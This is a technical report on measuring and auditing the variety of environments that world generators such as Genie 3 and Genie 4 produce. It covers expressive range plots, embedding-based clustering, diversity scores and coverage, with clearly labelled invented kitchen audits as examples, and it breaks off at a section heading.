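# Measuring and auditing the distribution of worlds a generative environment model produces

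## What does a world generator supply, and what would it mean to know its distribution?

A world generator is a model that produces interactive environments from a text description or a picture. A person or an AI agent can move around in these environments, which might be a canyon, a candy store or a kitchen. Researchers who trained agents in simulation used to depend on the small number of environments that programmers built by hand. A generator removes that shortage, but nobody looks at most of the worlds an agent practises in, so researchers have to measure what those worlds contain and how often.

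### Genie 3 and its successor

The main example here is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. The user supplies a text prompt and can then explore the result in real time for a few minutes, at 24 frames per second and 720p, according to Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*. The model, which runs without a game engine, predicts what happens next from the user's actions, as the two project leads explain in Google's *Ask a Techspert*.

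*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes how the previous version works. An encoder compresses video frames into grids of numbers. A large network predicts the next grid from the earlier ones and the key the player has pressed, and a decoder turns that grid back into a picture. The network is a diffusion model, which builds each prediction out of random noise, so the same prompt can lead to different places on different runs.

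Genie 3 also generates frame by frame, and its visual memory reaches back about a minute. During play, the user can type more text to change the weather or add objects and characters. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call these "promptable world events" and expect them to widen the range of what-if situations agents can learn from.

They also list five limits. The agent can perform only a narrow range of actions, which do not necessarily include the typed events. Several independent agents in one world are still hard to model. Real places are not reproduced with perfect geographic accuracy, legible text often appears only where the prompt supplies it, and a session lasts minutes rather than hours. The generator will therefore probably give an agent little practice at working around two other people in a kitchen, or at reading a label that nobody wrote into the prompt.

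The public version was more restricted. In *Project Genie*, Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) describe a web prototype that takes text and images, stops after 60 seconds and lacked the promptable events at its launch in January 2026. They warn that its worlds do not always closely follow the prompt or real-world physics. In May 2026 Google added Street View locations in the United States as starting points, as heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports, and the self-driving company Waymo uses the same model base to simulate rare traffic scenes.

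Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a newer version in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026, and Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced its release to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan in *Genie 4 is now available* on 18 November. It adds sound, including dialogue, and free-form edits during play. A scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, double the predecessor's limit according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. That comparison fits the 60-second cap of the public prototype better than the "few minutes" in the original Genie 3 announcement. Details still drift over time and objects abruptly change or vanish, according to TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*.

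### What is public about agents in these worlds

Google DeepMind has presented the Genie models as a source of training worlds from the start. In their workshop talk *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer (2025) spoke of an "unlimited curriculum" of simulations for agents. The supporting evidence is much smaller in scale. For the August 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind placed SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual settings, in Genie 3 worlds and gave it goals. The agent sent navigation actions to the generator, which simulated the result of each action without access to the goals.

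A few months later, the SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, used Genie 3 worlds for training. Their agent had previously learned only in research environments and commercial video games. They used urban worlds for training and natural ones for testing, with tasks that mostly involved finding the way to something, such as a lollipop in a candy store or a red mushroom. The agent attempted the urban tasks, a Gemini model scored the attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent then trained on its own scored experience. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in natural worlds.

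The SIMA Team describe this encouraging result as preliminary. It is also the only published description to be found of an agent training in Genie worlds, and it leaves out almost everything an auditor would ask for. The team do not state how many worlds they generated, which prompts they used, or what share of the worlds had stairs, crowds or rain. They classify the worlds only as "urban" or "natural". The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that Google DeepMind has said Genie 4 worlds could train agents like SIMA, but as of November 2026 the company appears to have published no account of such training.

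### Worlds as video and worlds as code

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys environments built for agents based on language models. It distinguishes neural synthesis, where a neural network itself acts as the environment, from symbolic synthesis, where the environment consists of explicit rules, usually program code. Genie belongs to the first family. In the second, a language model can write the program, which an ordinary computer then runs.

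The difference matters to an auditor because a program has a state that can be queried. The auditor can look up whether the stove is on, search the source for every object of a given kind, and restart the same world exactly. A video generator returns only pictures and perhaps sound. In several of their hand-built research environments, the SIMA Team could check an instruction such as "Lift the cube" against the recorded positions of objects. They had no such record in the Genie 3 worlds, so a Gemini model had to judge success from the video. Any count of what Genie worlds contain also has to rely on a human or machine judge, and is subject to that judge's mistakes.

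Reading one generated program, however, reveals what is in that world but very little about the next thousand. Before sampling, we know no more about the share of generated programs that include a staircase than about the share of generated videos that do. Li and colleagues, whose survey covers both families, find that methods for checking whether environments work correctly are well established, but that the evaluation of diversity, complexity and fidelity remains under-researched.

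### The distribution, written down

In this report, a *world* is one environment produced from one prompt and one random seed, the number that determines all the generator's random choices. A *rollout* is one run of a world under a particular sequence of actions. For example, Parker-Holder and colleagues show several Genie 2 videos that begin at the same frame and diverge as the player presses different keys, which is close to showing several rollouts of one world.

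Write c for a prompt and w for a world. Let q(c) be the *prompt distribution*, meaning how often each prompt is given to the generator, and let p(w | c) be the probability that prompt c yields world w, taken over all seeds. The *generator distribution* is then

P(w) = Σ_c q(c) · p(w | c)

where the sum runs over all prompts. In words: for each prompt, take the chance that it produces the world, weight it by how often that prompt occurs, and add up. The same formula works for a class of worlds in place of a single one, and classes are what an auditor uses in practice, because the chance of drawing exactly the same world twice is negligible.

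A made-up example shows why both factors matter. Suppose 90% of prompts ask for "a city street", and it rains in 5% of the resulting worlds. The other 10% ask for "a city street in autumn", and it rains in 30% of those. Rain then occurs in 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 7.5% of all worlds. If the two prompts become equally common, the figure rises to 17.5%, even though the model is unchanged.

So Genie 3's distribution of worlds depends on the supply of prompts, which has to be stated. Google's product manager told heise online that members of the public kept typing requests like "take me to New York", and Project Genie also offers a gallery of ready-made worlds and a randomizer for inspiration. A laboratory that writes prompts to train a robot will have a very different q. The other factor, p(w | c), depends on every model used to produce the world, so an update to any of them can change it.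 In Project Genie, an image model can draw a preview, which the user adjusts before the world starts. In Genie 4, according to The Indian Express, a Gemini model acts as a director that plans steps and checks frames.

The *target distribution* is how often the designer wants each kind of world or task to occur. It can differ from reality. For example, someone training a household robot may well want fires to be far more common in training than in real homes. The *experience distribution* is how often each situation occurs in the data the agent actually learns from. It can differ from the generator distribution because the training system may select some worlds over others, and because the agent's actions affect which situations it encounters. For example, an agent that never opens a door gets no data about the room behind it.

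### Why a generator is harder to examine than a dataset

A fixed dataset is finite, however large, so its owner can count its items, remove duplicates, search all of it for fires and report an exact figure for that dataset. A generator will produce another world whenever someone asks, so any figure about its output is an estimate from a sample. Unlimited output also doesn't imply variety, just as a die can be rolled forever but has only six faces.

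Older game-level generators also had effectively unlimited output, but they were easier to study because a programmer wrote the rules that placed each platform and obstacle. Anyone with the code could read off what the rules allowed and, often, with what probability. In a network like Genie 3, no single weight specifies how often pets appear or how steep stairs are. These properties result from the training data and the prompt together, without anyone setting them, and the available way to learn them is to generate worlds and examine them.

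A generated video world is hard to inspect because the generator computes only the frames that follow from the actions an agent takes. With the seed fixed, the world amounts to a rule that assigns a sequence of frames to every possible sequence of actions. An agent that picks one of four directions once a second has 4^60, or about 10^36, possible action sequences in a single minute, not counting any events a user types. An auditor who has watched one rollout has seen the frames for only one of those sequences.

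A generated world can contain surprises in places the agent hasn't visited or at later points in a run. Parker-Holder and colleagues published an outtake from Genie 2 in which a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. An auditor who classified worlds by their opening frame would have recorded this one as a garden and missed the ghost. A world that exists as code is easier to audit in this respect because its rules are complete before the agent moves, but working out everything those rules can lead to may still take a great many runs.

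### Why a learner is sensitive to the supply

Agents tend to learn whatever works in the worlds they are given, including habits that work nowhere else. An older OpenAI paper, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, measured this effect directly using CoinRun, a simple platform game built for the study. Hand-written rules generate the levels, and the agent has to reach a coin at the end of each one. The researchers trained nine agents for the same total number of steps. Eight practised on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, while the ninth got a fresh level every time, roughly two million in all. The researchers then tested every agent on levels that none of them had seen.

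Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, doing much better on those levels than on new ones. Some overfitting remained even at 16,000 levels, and the agent with an unrestricted supply of levels did best. In a separate maze game, a sizeable gap between performance on training levels and new ones persisted at 20,000 levels, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the game.

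These figures should not be carried over to Genie 3, because the CoinRun agents were small networks trained from scratch, whereas SIMA 2 is built on a Gemini model with broad prior knowledge. The CoinRun experiments also varied only the number of levels and drew training and test levels from the same generator, so they did not test the effect of a skewed supply. OpenAI does mention earlier work closer to that question, in which agents did poorly at difficulty settings they had not met in training. For Genie 3 too, the count that matters is plausibly the number of worlds that differ in ways relevant to the task. Two million seeds that yield variations on forty kitchens might serve a learner more like a small training set than a large one, and nobody could tell this from the number of seeds.

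### An invented audit

An *audit* is a planned examination of sampled worlds, meant to support a stated claim about the generator distribution. The audit below and all its numbers are invented. Later sections reuse the numbers because methods are easier to follow with familiar counts.

A company has a world generator for household scenes. An auditor draws prompts from the company's prompt distribution, generates 1,000 kitchens and sorts them into classes called *world types*. The kitchens fall into 180 types. Of these, 60 appear exactly once and 30 appear exactly twice, which leaves 880 kitchens spread over the other 90 types. The auditor also records that 62 kitchens contain a pet and none contains a fire.

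| Invented kitchen audit | Count |
|---|---|
| Kitchens sampled | 1,000 |
| World types found | 180 |
| Types that appear once | 60 |
| Types that appear twice | 30 |
| Kitchens with a pet | 62 |
| Kitchens with a fire | 0 |

About 6% of kitchens in the sample have a pet, and the generator's true rate under these prompts is probably close to that, provided that the auditor can recognise a pet and that the animal appears in the part of the rollout the auditor watched. The sample contains no kitchen fires, which is harder to interpret. The generator may be unable to produce one, or it may produce one in every five thousand kitchens. Even at that rate, a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none.

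## How can a sample of worlds be turned into a map of what the generator makes?

To sort 1,000 kitchens into 180 types, an auditor has to decide when two kitchens count as the same type. Researchers who study game-level generators usually choose a few measures, such as how flat a level is, and plot every sampled level by its scores. Makers of environments for language-model agents more often use an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to each environment so that similar ones lie close together. They then group or filter the environments by distance. Both methods produce a kind of map, crowded where the generator produces many worlds and empty where it produces few or none.

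There is no standard method for mapping what a generator makes from a sample of its worlds. *On the Evaluation of Procedural Level Generation Systems* (Withington, Cook and Tokarchuk, 2024) describes the consensus on how to evaluate new level generators as limited. Most of those generators are far simpler than Genie 3.

### Expressive range analysis

The plotting method dates from 2010, when researchers commonly presented a level generator by showing a few example levels, perhaps with figures on its speed. In *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, Smith and Whitehead (2010) objected that a generator of tens of thousands of levels is useless if many of them are effectively identical. They proposed running the generator many times, scoring every level on measures that describe it as a whole, and plotting the scores as a heatmap. Changing one of the generator's settings and redrawing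 the heatmap then shows what that setting does.

They tried this on Launchpad, their own generator for two-dimensional games in the style of *Super Mario World*. Launchpad first makes a rhythm of jumps and waits, and then turns each action into a piece of the level, such as a gap, an enemy or a moving platform. Their first measure, *linearity*, describes how closely the platforms follow a straight line. Take a level with n platforms whose midpoints have heights y₁ to yₙ, fit the best straight line through them by linear regression, and let ŷᵢ be the height of that line at platform i. The score is

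linearity = (1/n) · Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Confusingly, 0 means a perfectly straight level. A steady climb counts as just as straight as a flat corridor, because only the distance from the line matters.

The second measure, *leniency*, describes how forgiving a level is. Each gap or enemy scores 1, a spring 0.5, a moving platform −0.5 and a jump with no gap beneath it −1. A high score therefore means an unforgiving level. Smith and Whitehead chose these weights by intuition.

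Smith and Whitehead's heatmap of 10,000 Launchpad levels showed a clear bias towards straight levels and a slight bias towards unforgiving ones. They attributed the slight bias to Launchpad having more kinds of dangerous component. The bias towards straight levels surprised them. Late in development, they had added a rule that slightly raised a component's chance of appearing again once it had appeared, because the early levels lacked recognisable patterns. Upward jumps therefore tended to follow upward jumps, which built long straight climbs. Although they had written the code themselves, they say they would never have realised that so small a change had such wide effects without the analysis, so an auditor who can read a generator's rules still needs to sample its output.

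Changing Launchpad's settings also shifted the map. Evenly spaced rhythms gave the widest spread of levels, while denser and longer rhythms gave straighter ones. The nearest equivalent for a promptable generator is to change the prompt by one word, say from "a kitchen" to "a tidy kitchen", and draw a map for each prompt.

Launchpad also had a final filter that kept the levels that best fitted a designer's request. Only about 100 of the 10,000 levels scored well on it. When the request was for a straight path, the levels it kept were highly linear, so the full heatmap would have poorly represented the levels a player received. Anyone who publishes a map of generated worlds should therefore state whether the sample was taken before or after filtering.

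### Which measures to plot

A heatmap shows only two measures of the levels. Withington and Tokarchuk (2023), in *The Right Variety*, point out that levels can vary widely in those two measures and still be nearly the same in a third. For example, kitchens could vary a great deal in floor area and number of objects but all be brightly lit. A robot trained in them would get no practice in the dark, and its designer could not tell this from the plot.

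Adam Summerville's partial remedy, from *Expanding Expressive Range* (2018), is the *corner plot*, a grid of small plots in which the diagonal shows each measure alone and the other positions show pairs. He wanted researchers to rely less on methods that invite cherry-picking. A corner plot makes it harder to present only the flattering pair, but the grid grows quickly, with 153 pairs for 18 measures. It can also miss gaps that involve three measures at once. For example, a generator might make kitchens that are small and dark, small and cluttered, or dark and cluttered, but never one that is all three.

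Most researchers instead reuse Smith and Whitehead's pair of metrics, or at least the metrics' names. Withington and Tokarchuk found that later papers had computed "leniency" as an average difficulty over the level, or as the number of rewards minus the number of enemies. Two published heatmaps with the same axis label may therefore not be comparable.

Withington and Tokarchuk then tested a way of choosing the pair by calculation. They took 9,015 *Super Mario Bros.* levels, 9,000 of them from nine generators and 15 from the original game, and computed 18 measures for each. Half of the measures came from the level's layout, such as the number of solid tiles. The other half came from watching a game-playing program attempt the level, such as how often it jumped. They scored all 153 pairs on three criteria:

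- *Fitness independence.* Good levels should be spread across the plot. The researchers divided each plot into a 20 by 20 grid, worked out how far through the levels in each cell the program could get, and averaged over the cells. A low score means that playable levels crowd into a few cells.
- *Mutual correlation.* The two measures should not be near-copies of each other. The score is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether levels that rank high on one measure also rank high (or low) on the other.
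- *Alternative metric correlation.* The pair should stand in for the measures left off the plot. For each of the other 16 measures, the researchers took its stronger correlation with either member of the pair, ignoring the sign, and averaged the results.

The best pair on average rank combined the density of places where Mario can stand with the average height at which the program travelled. The worst combined the number of solid tiles with the number of contacts between solid tiles, which are close to being one measure under two names. The criteria often disagreed, however, as these ranks out of 153 show:

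| Pair of measures | Fitness independence | Mutual correlation | Alternative metric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing places and average height | 3 | 3 | 39 |
| Empty tiles and longest jump | 153 | 1 | 17 |
| Empty tiles and number of jumps | 133 | 106 | 1 |

Even the top pair on the last criterion had an average correlation of only 0.61 with the other measures. No two axes stood in for everything else, even in a game as simple as *Super Mario Bros.*

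One outlier level explains much of the longest-jump measure's poor result. It held so many enemies that the program bounced across their heads and stayed off the ground for 148 frames, while the longest jumps in the other levels ranged from 0 to 62 frames. Because the grid had to reach 148, all the other levels fell into roughly the first nine of its 20 columns. An auditor looking for unusual worlds will meet this problem constantly, because those worlds stretch the axes and squeeze the ordinary ones together.

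Of the 20 places in the researchers' lists of top pairs, 15 went to pairs that combined a layout measure with one from the program's play, although only 81 of the 153 possible pairs are of this kind. For a household generator, this would suggest plotting something like clutter against the time an agent takes to reach the sink. But Withington and Tokarchuk warn against extrapolating far from one game and one set of measures. They compared the best and worst plots by eye and did not test whether designers draw better conclusions from the best ones. I find their criteria most useful for ruling out bad pairs, since plotting two measures of the same thing is wasteful in any game.

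### Mapping places inside one world

A single number for a whole world does not show how much the world varies from place to place. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (Hervé, Withington and colleagues, 2023) plots individual locations instead of whole worlds. It uses entries from a competition in which programs build a settlement on an existing *Minecraft* landscape, so each location can be compared before and after building. For each sampled location, it computes 13 measures of what a player standing there can see and reach, such as the visible area and the longest line of sight.

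They then compressed the 13 numbers to two with principal component analysis, which builds new axes as weighted sums of the old ones so that the first few capture as much of the variation as possible. Each location became one point before building and another afterwards, and the arrow from the first to the second is its *generative shift*. The longest arrows marked the places that a settlement program had changed most, which the researchers could visit in the game.

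The same idea could be useful wherever a world passes through stages. An auditor could measure a Genie 3 street before and after a user types "heavy rain", and look first at the places that changed most. The auditor would have to find the same location in both versions, which is harder in generated video than in *Minecraft*. Even in *Minecraft*, matching took so much computing that Hervé and colleagues paired only 2% of locations.

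The two new axes captured about 65% of the variation in the 13 measures, so the map omits about a third of it. Hervé and colleagues also warn that two locations can have nearly the same arrow after completely different changes. Telling those changes apart requires checking the original measures or visiting the place.

### Filling the map on purpose

Ordinary sampling leaves parts of any map empty, and an empty cell can mean either that the generator cannot make such a level or that it seldom does. *Quality-diversity search* addresses this by searching for good levels in every part of the map. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (Gravina, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes its best-known version, MAP-Elites. The algorithm makes some random levels, scores them and puts each into the cell that matches its measures, keeping only the highest-scoring level in each cell.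 It then picks stored levels at random, alters or combines them, and places the results in the same way, until it has filled enough cells or run out of time.

Some cells stay empty no matter how long the search runs, because the measures depend on each other. Gravina and colleagues note that in one map of *Super Mario Bros.* scenes, the cells for killing an enemy without jumping were empty because the game does not allow it. An auditor therefore has to check whether any world could fill an empty cell before treating it as a gap in the generator.

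Bazzaz and Cooper (2025), in *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range*, used a more direct method. They plotted 2,302 short segments of *Super Mario* levels by density and difficulty and picked out the cells with fewer than ten. Their generator, Sturgeon, builds levels to satisfy stated constraints, so they could require an exact number of solid tiles and hazards. They ran it for 12 hours with each of three sets of rules about which tiles may sit together. It produced a level in 177 of 200 attempts under the strictest rules and in 313 of 315 under the loosest. Levels it generated at random covered quite different parts of the map.

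For the strictest rules, 21 of the 23 unsuccessful attempts ran out of time and two failed outright. A constraint solver can in principle prove that no level meets a given requirement. Genie 3 users can't get such a proof, because they can only type a prompt and see what comes out.

A map filled by deliberate search also no longer shows how often the generator makes each kind of level. A cell that took an hour of searching to fill and one that ordinary sampling fills constantly may both hold ten levels. The filled map shows what a generator *can* make much better than a random sample does, but it is nearly useless for predicting what an agent will usually meet.

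### From game levels to prompts

Expressive range analysis has mostly been applied to generators that start from random numbers. In *Axes of Characterizing Generative Systems*, Boucher, Smith and Telliel (2024) ask what would change for systems that people prompt in words. The analyst would have to choose prompts, which strongly affect the output. Random prompts to a general-purpose system would produce a lot of output unrelated to the intended use. The analyst would also need measures that stay meaningful across widely varied output, and a way to apply them to thousands of items.

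Boucher and colleagues provide terms for these choices but no experiment. Stating the prompt distribution narrows the first problem, since a map of household scenes need not describe everything Genie 3 could produce. Choosing measures is harder because linearity, for example, has no obvious meaning for a candy store scene.

### Embedding and clustering

Withington and Tokarchuk also tried using a neural network to compress the levels, so that nobody had to define in advance which kind of variety mattered. This approach is more attractive for a generator that makes worlds as different as canyons and kitchens, because few hand-made measures apply to both.

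The auditor draws prompts from the stated prompt distribution, generates the kitchens, and saves the prompt, seed and model version with each one. Kitchens that share a prompt tend to look alike, so a thousand kitchens from a thousand prompts provide more information about the whole distribution than a thousand from ten prompts. Running a smaller set of prompts with many seeds each is still useful for measuring how much variety the seeds add on their own.

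The auditor next records each kitchen. The opening frame is easy to save, but it would miss surprises like the ghost in the Genie 2 garden. Running the same short script in every kitchen, for example turning a full circle, walking forward and trying the nearest door, gives a fairer record, because differences between recordings then come from the kitchens and not from the choice of actions. In earlier game research, Chang and Smith, whose work Hervé and colleagues describe, mapped a game from images of people or programs playing it instead of from the level files. If a world exists as code, the auditor can also save the program and its starting state.

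A trained network then turns each recording into an embedding. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained on captioned images. CLIP works on single images, so the simplest method is to embed many frames and average them, but averaging dilutes brief events. A one-minute rollout at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, and a fire visible for two seconds appears in 48 of them, which make up about 3% of the average. A separate embedding for each few-second segment would preserve more information about the fire.

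The auditor can form the clusters with *k-means*, which needs the number of clusters in advance and assigns every kitchen to the nearest cluster centre. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with every kitchen in its own cluster and merges the closest clusters until the remaining gaps exceed a threshold. I would choose hierarchical clustering for an audit because it can leave an unusual kitchen in its own cluster, whereas k-means will often group it with the nearest ordinary ones.

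Either method should run on the full embeddings. A *t-SNE* plot, which reduces them to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together, is useful for browsing, but the sizes of its clumps and the distances between them can be misleading.

A person or a vision-language model then looks at some kitchens from each cluster and writes a name, such as "narrow galley kitchen". People can test that name better on a random sample of the cluster than on its most typical members, which will nearly always fit. If people check 10 random kitchens from a galley cluster of 40 and find that 2 are open-plan, the best guess is that 8 of the 40 are misplaced, although with so few checks the real number could easily be half or double that.

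Finally, the auditor repeats the analysis with a different embedding and a different number of clusters to see which findings hold. The second embedding should be of a different kind, perhaps computed from written descriptions of each kitchen, because two image networks with similar training may fail to capture the same features. Nobody appears to have published such a map for Genie 3 or Genie 4.

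### What makers of agent environments do

Developers of program-based environments already use parts of this procedure, mostly to build a varied collection rather than to measure a generator. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model invents apps and websites for agents to practise on. The model writes short scenario descriptions, starting from the names of 100 popular sites. A classifier keeps those in which an agent would have to create, read, change or delete records. The researchers then remove near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, and cap any category that has grown too large. Each of the 1,000 remaining scenarios becomes a working program, averaging about 35 tools and 2,000 lines of code.

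The cap suggests that the language model would otherwise return to the same few categories, although Wang and colleagues do not say in that account how strong this tendency is. The cap also makes the finished collection a poor guide to the raw generator's distribution. An agent that trains on the 1,000 environments sees a curated mixture, which differs from what the language model produces without the later steps.

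The embedding method compares scenarios before any database or tool exists. Two scenarios that sound different, such as a library and a car-rental firm, could still become nearly the same program for lending things out and taking them back. Comparing the finished databases and tools would test for this.

Li and colleagues list several other uses in their survey. *EnvScaler* (2026), a set of 191 programmed environments, uses embedding similarity and t-SNE plots to check how widely its topics spread. *V-GameGym* clusters code from large repositories to pick varied starting points for games. For video, *Genie Envisioner*, which is not one of Google's Genie models, generates several videos from one instruction and compares their CLIP embeddings. This produces a single score rather than a map, and it measures variety only within one prompt.

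### Clustering against a reference sample

A map of only generated kitchens can show that galley kitchens are uncommon, but to judge whether they are too uncommon, the auditor needs a reference sample, such as kitchens the designer has picked to represent the target distribution. Game researchers make a similar comparison with heatmaps. Bazzaz and Cooper note that people who train a level generator on existing levels compare its range with that of the originals, hoping the two will match.

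*Differential clustering* applies this comparison to embeddings. The auditor pools the generated and reference kitchens, clusters them together without telling the algorithm which is which, and then looks at where each cluster's members came from. If cluster k holds aₖ of the n generated kitchens and bₖ of the m reference kitchens, the ratio

rₖ = (aₖ / n) / (bₖ / m)

is above 1 for a type that the generator over-produces and below 1 for one that it under-produces. Here is an invented result for the 1,000 generated kitchens and a reference set of 500:

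| Cluster | Generated (of 1,000) | Reference (of 500) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen with an island | 210 | 35 | 3 |
| Narrow galley | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Counters covered in clutter | 15 | 60 | 0.125 |
| Kitchen with a missing wall | 12 | 0 | – |

This generator produces roomy showroom kitchens but few of the cramped, messy ones where a household robot would struggle. The missing walls appear only in the generated sample, so someone has to look at them to find out whether they are glitches or a legitimate kind of kitchen that the reference set lacks. In small clusters, a difference can easily be due to chance, as with the ratio of 1.5 from three generated kitchens and one reference kitchen. It takes a formal test to tell when a difference is too large for chance to explain.

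The comparison can also fail if the two samples come from different media. Suppose the reference kitchens are photographs and the generated ones are slightly smooth-looking video frames. The embedding may reflect that smoothness more than the furniture, so nearly all the photographs land in some clusters and nearly all the frames in others. The ratios would then look dramatic, but the designer could learn almost nothing about kitchens from them. Compressing and resizing both samples in the same way helps somewhat, as does clustering on written descriptions instead of pictures.

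### What each kind of map misses

Hand-chosen measures miss any property the auditor didn't think to measure. If the auditor's list covers floor area, brightness and clutter, the audit won't detect that a generator hangs every cupboard at the same height. But everyone can see what is on the list and argue about it. Smith and Whitehead could trace their straight levels back to one rule because linearity has a definition that relates to platforms and jumps, whereas a direction in an embedding usually has no such definition.

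Embeddings cover more features without anyone having to list them, but they miss differences that the network's training didn't teach it to represent. A network trained on captions may barely distinguish a kitchen with a knife on the floor from one without, since few captions mention the floor. The knife matters more than the colour of the walls for a robot working in the kitchen, or for a child who is there with it.

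An auditor can test for this by making known changes to a world. The auditor adds the knife to a kitchen and measures how far the embedding moves, then does the same after repainting the walls instead. If repainting moves the embedding much further, the clusters will probably group kitchens by colour scheme, with the dangerous ones spread across them. These changes are easy to make when the world is written in code. For a video world, the auditor would have to edit the frames, or generate pairs and accept that other details will also change.

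An embedding computed from a picture cannot distinguish two worlds that look the same but follow different rules. For example, two kitchens might have the same opening frame, but pulling the oven door opens it in one and turns on the gas in the other. Any network that receives only that frame must return the same embedding for both. Only a rollout in which the agent pulls the door can tell them apart, so the recording script has to include that action. The script covers only the actions its author thought of, so in this respect the embedding method has the same weakness as hand-chosen measures.

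Embedding the source code does not fully solve the problem. Swapping a "less than" for a "greater than" can reverse a rule while leaving the text almost unchanged, and two programs with different variable names can behave identically. But an auditor can also run the code and group worlds by behaviour. Wang and colleagues already judge an agent's work in their environments by comparing the database before and after it acts. An auditor could run the same sequence of operations in several similar environments and group them by how the database changed.

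Clustering can also hide a feature that is spread across many clusters. The invented sample has 62 kitchens with a pet. If the embedding mostly reflects layout, those 62 may be spread across forty layout types, with one or two in each, and no cluster will be labelled "kitchen with a pet". The auditor found the pets by checking every kitchen for one. A map should therefore also list the features the designer cares about, such as pets, stairs or open flames, with a separate count for each.

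### How many types of kitchen are there?

The figure of 180 types depends on a setting that the auditor chose. With hierarchical clustering, that setting is the distance at which two groups of kitchens stop merging. Here is how the same 1,000 invented kitchens might come out at three thresholds:

| Merging threshold | Types | Types that appear once | Types that appear twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (strict) | 420 | 230 | 70 |
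| 0.2 (the audit's choice) | 180 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.4 (loose) | 40 | 5 | 3 |

At the strict setting, moving the kettle to the other side of the sink may create a new type. At the loose one, kitchens with gas and induction hobs are grouped together, though a robot should treat the two hobs very differently. Every row describes the same kitchens, so "the generator makes 420 types of kitchen" and "the generator makes 40 types of kitchen" are both accurate reports of this sample, but neither means much without the threshold. The same threshold can't be reused with another embedding, since a distance of 0.2 in one network's space may correspond to 0.05 or 0.6 in another's.

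I don't think there is one correct threshold, but some are more useful than others for a given purpose. An auditor could show people pairs of kitchens at various distances and ask whether a household robot would need to behave differently in the two. The auditor can then set the threshold near the distance at which most answers change from no to yes, and also publish the counts for a stricter and a looser threshold.

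It is best to pick the threshold before looking at the counts. The number of types that appear once falls from 230 in the top row to 5 in the bottom row, and standard estimates of how much remains unseen use that number. An auditor who picks the threshold afterwards can make the same generator look almost fully explored or barely explored.

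## How are variety and coverage scored?

The number of world types in a sample depends on where the auditor stops merging clusters. Other scores use the distances between worlds without clustering them, and give one number for the whole sample. A designer could use that number to choose between two versions of a generator, but only if an agent also learns more from the version with the higher score.

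### Average pairwise distance and the Vendi score

*Average pairwise distance* is the simplest of these scores. The auditor measures the distance between the embeddings of every two worlds in the sample and takes the mean. For n worlds x₁ to xₙ,

average pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j.

The *Vendi score* estimates how many entirely different worlds would be as varied as the sample. The auditor fills in a table of similarities between all the worlds, with 1 for identical worlds and 0 for worlds that have nothing in common, and divides every entry by n. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ:

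Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The eigenvalues add up to 1. In simple cases, each non-zero eigenvalue is the share of the sample that one group of identical worlds makes up.

Suppose a sample consists of two identical kitchens and two identical garages, and a kitchen has nothing in common with a garage. After division by 4, the table is:

| | Kitchen | Kitchen | Garage | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
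| Kitchen | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0 |
| Garage | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Garage | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |

If a model produces two identical kitchens and two identical garages, and the kitchens have zero similarity to the garages, the 4 × 4 similarity matrix divided by 4 has eigenvalues ½, ½, 0 and 0. The zeros add nothing to the entropy, which is −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy, so it is 2. Four unrelated worlds would score 4, and four copies of one world would score 1. Three identical kitchens and a garage would score about 1.75, because the score also falls when one kind of world dominates.

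Real kitchens always have something in common, so the Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity measure. If every pair of the 1,000 kitchens in the invented audit had a similarity of 0.9, the score would be about 2.8. If a different embedding gave every pair a similarity of 0.5, the same kitchens would score about 63. Vendi scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same embedding and samples of the same size.

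### Coverage by nearest neighbours

*Nearest-neighbour coverage* requires a reference set, such as 500 kitchens the designer has picked. The auditor draws a ball around each reference kitchen, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference kitchens. Coverage is the share of reference kitchens with at least one generated kitchen inside their ball. The balls are smaller where the reference kitchens are closer together.

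### How the scores can rise without useful variety

Average pairwise distance can be high even when a sample consists mostly of copies. Suppose the only feature is brightness, from 0 to 1. A thousand kitchens spread evenly over that range have an average distance of about 0.33. If the generator instead makes 500 copies of a kitchen with brightness 0 and 500 copies of one with brightness 1, the average rises to 0.50.

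The Vendi score of those copies would be at most 2, so it detects repetition much better. But trivial changes can still inflate it if the embedding exaggerates them. One kitchen in 50 colour schemes would score close to 50 if the embedding treated the schemes as unrelated. Broken worlds raise both scores too, since a kitchen with a missing wall or a melting table lies far from everything else.

Broken kitchens do not lower coverage, and they raise it only if they fall inside a reference ball. If 900 of a generator's 1,000 kitchens were broken, the other 100 could still reach full coverage. Coverage also rises when the auditor generates more worlds or chooses a larger k. A varied list of prompts can raise all three scores even when the model adds little variety of its own.

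### Counting how many samples fall where they are needed

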